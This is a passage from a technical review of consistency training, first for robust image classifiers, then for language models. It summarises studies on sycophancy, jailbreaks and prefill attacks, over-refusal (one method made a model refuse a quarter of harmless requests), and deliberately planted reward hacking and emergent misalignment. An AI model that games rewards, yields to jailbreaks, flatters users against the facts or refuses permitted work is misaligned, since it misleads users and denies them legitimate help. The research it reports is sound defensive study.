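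In Yang's comparison on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, HAT had 86.98% clean accuracy and 54.63% under AutoAttack, 1.1 and 0.3 points more than TRADES. On CIFAR-100, HAT was slightly more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack (29.42% against 29.07%) but had almost two points less clean accuracy (60.42% against 62.23%). If excessive margins were the main cause of lost clean accuracy, limiting them should have raised clean accuracy on both datasets.

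### Whether hard examples are learned too well

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that robust training already makes outputs too similar on the images where it fails. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that a model fails on hard adversarial examples because it hasn't learned to treat them like the clean originals.

Wang and Liu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on clean images, on randomly perturbed images, and with Mądry's method. They attacked the last model with 20-step PGD and the other two with random noise. For each image, they measured the mean squared difference between the logits before and after the perturbation. They then compared these differences for images the model still classified correctly and those it got wrong.

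The logits moved further on the failures than on the successes in the models trained on clean or randomly perturbed images, but less far in the model trained with Mądry's method. Wang and Liu conclude that this training has made the model insensitive to the perturbation on hard images, which leaves the decision boundary too close to those images.

The measurement is interesting but doesn't establish that conclusion. Whether a prediction changes depends on its lead as well as on how far the logits move, so a small movement can be enough when the lead is narrow. The failures also include images that the model misclassified before the attack, which required no movement. Failures could therefore show smaller movements even if more similarity would have helped. Mądry's method also has no term comparing the two outputs, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of a KL penalty.

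RPAT (Robust Perception Adversarial Training) allows the logits to change but encourages them to change at a steady rate. It takes the midpoint between x and x′ and penalises any difference between the logit changes over the two halves of the path. Bridged adversarial training also uses a midpoint, but it penalises the changes themselves.

In the running example, the "cat" logit goes from 3.0 to 2.7 to 2.4, and the other logits also change steadily. The RPAT penalty is therefore zero even though the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog". The rest of the loss has to train the model to keep predicting the right class.

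Wang and Liu added the penalty to existing methods on ResNet-18 networks and averaged three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean: without | Clean: with RPAT | AutoAttack: without | AutoAttack: with RPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's method | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry's method | 56.56% | 58.22% | 25.02% | 24.88% |
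| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% | 57.50% | 24.51% | 25.05% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Mądry's method | 46.32% | 47.68% | 17.07% | 17.77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% | 48.77% | 16.60% | 16.92% |

Clean accuracy rose in all six TRADES rows, and robust accuracy rose in four. With MART on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44%. The TRADES gains are evidence that a steady change in the logits helps, but the KL term was still part of the loss, so they don't count against it.

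### The 2026 follow-up

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish labels from outputs. They write that robustness requires the same prediction throughout the perturbation set, but not the same "perception", meaning the model's internal representation of the input. They would encourage the representation to change with the input as long as the label stays the same.

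Their main experiment concerns "boundary samples", images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual radius (0.8/255). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with Mądry's method and reduced the perturbations on these images to that smaller size or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and appropriately small perturbations improved clean accuracy. When they instead reduced the perturbations on the other correctly classified images, robustness fell sharply.

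This suggests that forcing stability on the most fragile images achieves little. But the two groups differ in size, and changing how a model trains on a small group would normally matter less than changing how it trains on a large one. The earlier experiment behind MART avoided this problem by comparing groups of equal size.

The resulting method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training), uses smaller perturbations on boundary samples and adds a new consistency term. For this term, RAAT takes two augmented versions of an image, such as different crops, finds an adversarial version of each, and blends the two adversarial images. It then trains the model so that its output on the blend matches the average of its outputs on the two unattacked versions.

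This is still a form of output similarity. If the model gives both unattacked versions the same output, the term pushes the output on the blended adversarial image towards that output. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that the term discourages curvature in the model's response, but the proof assumes that the perturbation shrinks to zero.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.67% and 47.62% for TRADES. With a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT again had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (87.54% to 85.35%) and nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack (51.76% to 51.88%).

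The comparison with Consistency-AT is more revealing, because it explicitly trains a model to give similar outputs on adversarial versions of two augmentations. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% under AutoAttack, both within 0.3 points of RAAT. On CIFAR-100, their clean accuracy was the same, 58.53%, and RAAT led by 0.26 points under AutoAttack. If output similarity were a major cause of the trade-off, Consistency-AT should have done much worse than RAAT.

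### Tuning the weight

Supporters of KL can reply that training doesn't have to keep the outputs completely constant. Lowering β lets the outputs change more, and in the ResNet-18 sweep by Zhang and colleagues it raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

With larger networks and more data, lowering β can raise clean accuracy with much less loss of robustness. In the squared-error experiments on CIFAR-10 by Pang and colleagues, reducing β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged (60.78% to 60.89%). Evaluations of new methods should therefore include a TRADES model with β tuned for the same network and data, since tuning β alone may improve on β = 6.

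But β applies equally to clear and ambiguous images. In the digit example, reducing it to 1 gives probabilities of 0.84 and 0.78 for "4", still far from the readers' 0.95 and 0.65. Reducing it to 0.1 gives 0.92 and 0.70, much closer to the readers' values, but on CIFAR-10 that weight left the ResNet-18 with a robust accuracy of only 26.5%. For perturbations that change the true label, any positive β penalises the correct response, so the engineer has to change the perturbation set instead.

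## Whether token-level agreement secures the same answer in language models

A language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, often hundreds before it reaches an answer, whereas an image classifier makes one per input. When a user rewords a prompt or adds irrelevant text, the model should still give the same final answer or the same refusal. That condition gives no usable gradient either, so engineers train on smooth differences between token distributions or between activations inside the network. Keeping these differences small is a less reliable way to preserve the final answer than it is for images, because small differences add up over a long response.

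### From tokens to answers

To write a response, a language model computes a softmax distribution over its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Let P be the resulting distribution over whole responses to the clean prompt, and Q the distribution for the reworded prompt. Let p_t and q_t be the two distributions for token t after the same earlier tokens (the prefix). The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of Q/P is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over responses drawn from Q gives the chain rule for KL:

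KL(Q||P) = Σ_t E KL(q_t||p_t),

where E is the average over prefixes that the model writes in response to the reworded prompt. For KL(P||Q), the prefixes must come from the clean prompt instead.

Many training methods use teacher forcing, which feeds the model a fixed text and computes its distribution at every position, regardless of what the model would have written. This takes little compute because a single pass covers the whole text, but it estimates the sequence KL correctly only if the text is sampled from the distribution the KL averages over.

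Suppose a model opens its response with "Yes" 1% of the time on the clean prompt and 10% of the time on the reworded one, and with "No" otherwise. After "No", the continuations have the same distribution under both prompts. After "Yes", the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the reworded one. With q for the reworded prompt and p for the clean one, KL(q_t||p_t) is 0.144 for the opening and 1.76 for what follows "Yes". The true sequence KL is 0.144 + 0.1 × 1.76 = 0.32. Teacher forcing on clean responses gives 0.144 + 0.01 × 1.76 = 0.16, half the true value, because the continuations differ only after "Yes" and clean responses rarely begin with it.

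Extracting the final answer from each response can't increase the KL divergence, provided the same rule is used for both prompts. The KL between the two answer distributions is therefore at most the sequence KL, and by Pinsker's inequality no answer's probability can differ between the prompts by more than √(KL/2).

A small KL per token can still allow the answer to change. A mean of 0.001 over 200 tokens sums to 0.2, and Pinsker's inequality then allows the probability of an answer to shift by up to √0.1, or about 0.32. A shift can nearly reach this limit. If one of two possible answers falls from 0.655 to 0.345, the other becomes more likely, yet the KL between the answer distributions is only 0.199. The whole divergence could also occur at the one token that decides the answer. Over 2,000 tokens, the same mean sums to 2, and Pinsker's inequality no longer rules out any change in the answer's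 probability.

Even a KL divergence of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer if the model samples its tokens. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two sampled responses to the same prompt agree 54% of the time.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, removes the randomness of sampling but makes near-ties matter more. Suppose the first token is "First" with probability 0.501 and "Since" with probability 0.499, and the model always answers 12 after "First" and 15 after "Since". If rewording the prompt swaps the two probabilities, the sequence KL is 0.000008 and the share of sampled responses that answer 12 moves by 0.2 points, but the greedy answer changes from 12 to 15. After the changed token, the model continues from a different text, while the per-token KL compares predictions under the two prompts only after the same prefix.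 Many of these changes are harmless, such as a switch between synonyms, but a long response contains hundreds of places where one could occur.

### Prompt-invariant RLVR

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model writes several responses to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Tang, Zhou and colleagues applied RLVR to models that answer questions about images and found that the gains were fragile (*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, 2026). On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 48.1% with the instructions used in training and 41.4% with reworded ones.

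Their method, prompt-invariant RLVR (PIRL), starts from a condition on answers. Take a pool of at least two rewordings of a prompt, and let A₁ and A₂ be the distributions of extracted answers under two rewordings drawn at random. A response with no answer in the requested format counts as a separate outcome. The condition is that

E KL(A₁||A₂) ≤ ε.

If the condition holds, then on average the expected reward differs between two rewordings by at most √(ε/2) times the range of the reward. An ε of 0.02, for example, allows a difference of up to a tenth of the range. The condition does not constrain the reasoning, so the model may reach the same answer by different routes. It also applies only to rewordings in the pool.

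PIRL doesn't train on this condition directly. Each update has three parts:

1. Draw one of five instruction templates.
2. Search for a small change to the embeddings of the instruction (the vectors that represent its tokens) that lowers the model's reward. The image and the question stay the same.
3. Update the model to earn more reward on the changed prompt and to lower a consistency term.

With q_t as the token distribution on the changed prompt and p_t on the clean one, the consistency term for a response of T tokens is

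(1/T) Σ_t KL(q_t||p_t),

with a stop-gradient on p_t, as in virtual adversarial training, though the KL runs in the opposite direction.

The reward also differs from the usual one, which is 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. PIRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for the wrong format, plus a very small bonus for similarity in meaning.

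Tang and colleagues state that the consistency term is "not a strict upper bound" on the answer-level divergence. The term divides by response length, and their implementation uses teacher forcing, so the chain rule doesn't apply exactly. The step from responses to answers also requires the same extraction rule for both prompts, but different templates can specify different answer formats. A changed embedding may not correspond to any wording a user could type. They leave open whether lowering the term lowers the divergence between answers.

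The ablation doesn't settle the question. It reports average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, with the training template and with reworded templates:

| Training | Training template | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 41.9% | −2.3 |
| New reward and adversary, one template | 44.3% | 43.4% | −0.9 |
| New reward, five templates, no adversary | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | 44.5% | 45.1% | +0.6 |

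Tang and colleagues treat differences within 1.5 points as inconclusive. Removing the adversary lowers the score by only 0.6 points, and presumably removes the KL term too, since that term compares the clean prompt with the adversary's. Training with the adversary and the new reward but without the extra templates improves on GRPO by 1.4 points, which is also inconclusive. Only the runs with several templates show clear gains. Tang and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't isolate what the adversary contributes, and say only that adding it does no detectable harm.

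Across all seven benchmarks, the same 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 2.9 points of accuracy under rewording after GRPO, 1.1 after GRPO with five templates and 0.1 after PIRL. For a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the losses were 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5. However, accuracy can stay the same even when answers change. If a model gets half the questions right under one template and the other half right under another, its accuracy is the same both times, although every answer has changed. A direct test of the answer-level condition would compare answers question by question.

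### Copying the response to the clean prompt

Sycophancy and jailbreaks, two well-known failures of language models, fit the consistency framework closely. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is added text that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model often responds well to the clean prompt but badly to the "wrapped" prompt, which adds the opinion or the manipulative text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to respond as well to the wrapped prompt as to the clean one.

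Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an existing method, has the model write a response y to the clean prompt before training begins. It then trains the model to produce y from the wrapped prompt by minimising

−Σ_t log q_t(y_t),

where y_t is token t of the response and q_t is the model's distribution given the wrapped prompt and the earlier tokens of y. This is teacher forcing, but here it suits the divergence. If y is a random draw from P, the loss averages to KL(P||Q) plus the entropy of P, and the entropy is constant because P comes from the model as it was before training. The prefixes come from the clean prompt, as KL(P||Q) requires. BCT's loss therefore has a firmer link to the final answer than PIRL's consistency term, although a single response per prompt gives a noisy estimate.

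Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, ignores the response altogether. Its loss is the average of

‖h_{t,l}(wrapped) − h⁰_{t,l}(clean)‖²

over layers l and token positions t. Here h is the activation vector that each layer passes on to the next, h⁰ is the same vector in the model before training, and a stop-gradient holds h⁰ fixed. The positions are those of the longest stretch of text with which both prompts end. No divergence between answers appears in this loss, and even a value of zero wouldn't fix the answer, because the model can still attend to the wrapper while it writes. When the experimenters copied the clean activations directly into a small model, it resisted a user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining failures to factual errors or to the model attending to the suggestion during the response.

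The table covers two of the five trained models. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, and the last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful. Separate training runs produced the sycophancy and jailbreak results.

| Model and training | Resists wrong suggestion | MMLU | Jailbreak success, ClearHarm | Harmless requests answered |
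|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

Both methods work about equally well on sycophancy. BCT stops far more jailbreaks, but the Gemini model trained with it also refuses a quarter of the harmless requests. Part of the reason for these wrong refusals is how the experimenters chose among runs, since some BCT settings improved safety less but caused fewer of them.

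BCT's cross-entropy and ACT's activation distance measure quite different things. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to be less sycophantic, BCT increased the distance between activations and ACT hardly lowered the cross-entropy, yet both methods reduced sycophancy. A surrogate loss therefore does not have to be low for the model to show the behaviour that the loss stands in for.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

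BCT only ever trains the model on prefixes from good responses. If a jailbreak still gets the model to begin complying, the model is then continuing a kind of text that the training never covered. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), which Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, introduced, the model writes its own response y to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, given the clean prompt, scores each token of that response. The loss for token t is

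log q_t(y_t) − log p_t(y_t),

where p_t is the frozen copy's distribution. Averaged over the model's responses, the sum of these terms is exactly KL(Q||P), with prefixes from the wrapped prompt as the chain rule requires. In the "Yes" and "No" example, OPCT would sample the dangerous opening 10% of the time and correct what follows it, while training on clean responses would include it 1% of the time.

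Averaged over three models, OPCT lowered the rate at which models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT lowered it to 11.2%. Han and colleagues also sampled an answer to both versions of each question and measured how often the two answers matched, which is closer to the discrete target than accuracy is. The answers matched more than 88% of the time for all three OPCT models.

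OPCT and BCT both cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to 0–4%. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. OPCT withstood it on about 99% of the harmful behaviours tested. The paper gives conflicting figures for BCT, with 87% in the abstract, 13% in the introduction and about 95% in the results section. The model-by-model results support the last figure. The attacker broke through BCT on 12% of behaviours for one model and 4% for another, compared with 0% and 1% for OPCT, and the two methods were about equal on the third. OPCT's lead on the first two models is therefore smaller than the abstract's figure implies.

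BCT and OPCT differ more in their effect on capabilities. Han and colleagues tested each model on science questions, instruction-following and mathematics. After sycophancy training, BCT lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. After jailbreak training, BCT left the same model with single-digit accuracy on all three tests. Irpan and colleagues saw no drop that severe on MMLU, so BCT doesn't always cause one, and the result may depend on the model or the training settings.

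OPCT also takes more compute, because the model has to generate new responses throughout training and the frozen copy has to score them. It can only train the model to do what the frozen copy already does on the clean prompt.

### Attention and other internal targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two losses on the inside of the network, both of which use the original model's state on the clean prompt as the reference:

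- **Attention consistency training** minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention weights on the clean and wrapped prompts, averaged over layers, attention heads and shared token positions. Attention weights form a probability distribution over earlier tokens, which determines how much each one contributes.
- **MLP consistency training** minimises 1 minus the cosine similarity between hidden activations in the feed-forward (MLP) part of each layer, averaged over layers and shared positions.

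The evaluation measured how much more often a model picks a wrong option after the prompt suggests it, as a fraction of the same increase in the untrained model. Averaged over five models, the fraction was 0.019 for the attention loss and 0.19 for the MLP loss, and both beat BCT.

BCT did better than the internal losses when the attacker interfered with the response instead of the prompt. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. BCT reduced the extra compliance from such attacks to zero, while the internal losses did not help. This is probably because prompt tokens come before the inserted words, so their activations are the same with and without the attack, and a loss on the prompt has nothing to reduce.

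Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one problem affected others, using Gemma 3 27B. BCT on jailbreaks cut the sycophancy measure to 0.42 of its original value. In the same comparison, jailbreaks succeeded about as often as before (51%, up from 49%). BCT against "frustration" (distressed replies after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work) lowered the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.54 but raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

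They report that every trained model stayed within 0.02% of the original on samples of MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. That is surprisingly close, since 0.02% is one question in 5,000.

### Voting on a hard label

Flip-Flop Consistency uses a target much closer to the discrete one. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, start with a classification question, such as whether one sentence implies another, and put it to the model in V different templates. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer c, that answer becomes the label for all of them. If no answer has a majority, training skips the question. The main loss is

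(λ/V) Σ_v −log Q_v(c),

where Q_v(c) is the probability of answer c under template v, and λ is a weight. Two further terms act on the token distributions for the answer. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the templates that favour c most confidently. The other, which applies unless all the templates already agree confidently, is the KL divergence from each remaining template's distribution to the average of the confident ones.

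For single-token answers, the main loss is ordinary cross-entropy with c as the label, so it has the guarantee that KL lacks. The share of templates that disagree with the majority is at most the average loss (without λ) divided by ln 2.

The experiments compared this method with swarm distillation, an older method that uses KL to pull together the outputs of pairs of templates. The table gives averages over 11 datasets for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agreement is the probability that two random templates lead to the same answer, and F₁ measures accuracy out of 100.

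| Training | Change in agreement | Change in F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Majority label only | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Full Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.6 points | +8.9 points |

The majority label accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the divergence terms add nothing to average agreement. Training on pairwise divergence alone slightly lowered agreement, which is the clearest evidence here that similar distributions can still produce different answers. The full method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement by 14.2 points and its F₁ by 8.0. Hejabi and colleagues tested only short answers from a fixed list, not longer responses.

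The majority answer can be wrong, however. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the Qwen model's agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while its F₁ fell from 11.5 to 10.0. On the hardest of three sets of inference questions, agreement rose by 16 points, but F₁ reached only 35.8.

### When the model agrees on bad behaviour

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the behaviour to be made consistent is bad from the start. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

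- reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice;
- reliance on spurious correlations, such as linking the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review to a particular rating;
- sycophancy about arithmetic.

Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training to the resulting 108 faulty models in 602 runs and measured how often each model misbehaved before and after. Two were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model generates its own training labels, for example by choosing its most confident response, revising a draft or keeping only answers that agree across formats.

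BCT and ACT had the largest effects. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour and the share of the 20 runs in which that rate fell.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 points (100%) | −48.5 points (95%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 points (95%) | −17.5 points (95%) |
| Spurious correlations | +9.5 points (30%) | −13.2 points (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points (10%) | +10.0 points (35%) |

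The increase in sycophancy under ACT is far beyond chance, but the split between runs under BCT is not. Across all methods, sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, compared with 63% for reward hacking and 72% for emergent misalignment.

Africa and Mani think consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. As evidence, they compared the labels from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts, and found about ten times as much KL divergence for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two models doesn't directly measure how stable one model's behaviour is when someone rewords a prompt.

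Agreement may also explain less of the improvement in the table than it appears to. In a control experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own greedy responses with no selection or comparison. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, by averages of 7.1 and 0.8 points, while sycophancy barely changed. They conclude that training on the model's own output causes much of the reduction, and that selecting or revising responses causes the rise in sycophancy. The control was for the five label-generating methods, so it doesn't explain the much larger effects of BCT and ACT.

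The faults were also artificial, and language models did much of the scoring. Sycophancy increased mainly in models without instruction tuning. The average change was 19.8 points for the Llama base models and −0.2 for the instruction-tuned versions, so a typical deployed assistant may be at less risk. But Africa and Mani also tested compliance with harmful requests, which was unrelated to the four faults. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

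The results for sycophancy are the reverse of those that Irpan and colleagues reported for the same two methods. Africa and Mani attribute this to the clean responses. Irpan's models usually gave unbiased answers when the prompt contained no opinion, so copying those answers reduced sycophancy. The faulty models were often sycophantic on clean prompts too, so training copied the sycophancy. Neither loss distinguishes the two cases, just as KL in a classifier is zero when both predictions are wrong in the same way, so the answers need a separate check. PIRL has a reward for correct answers. In the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had refused the clean request, because they recognised that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe.
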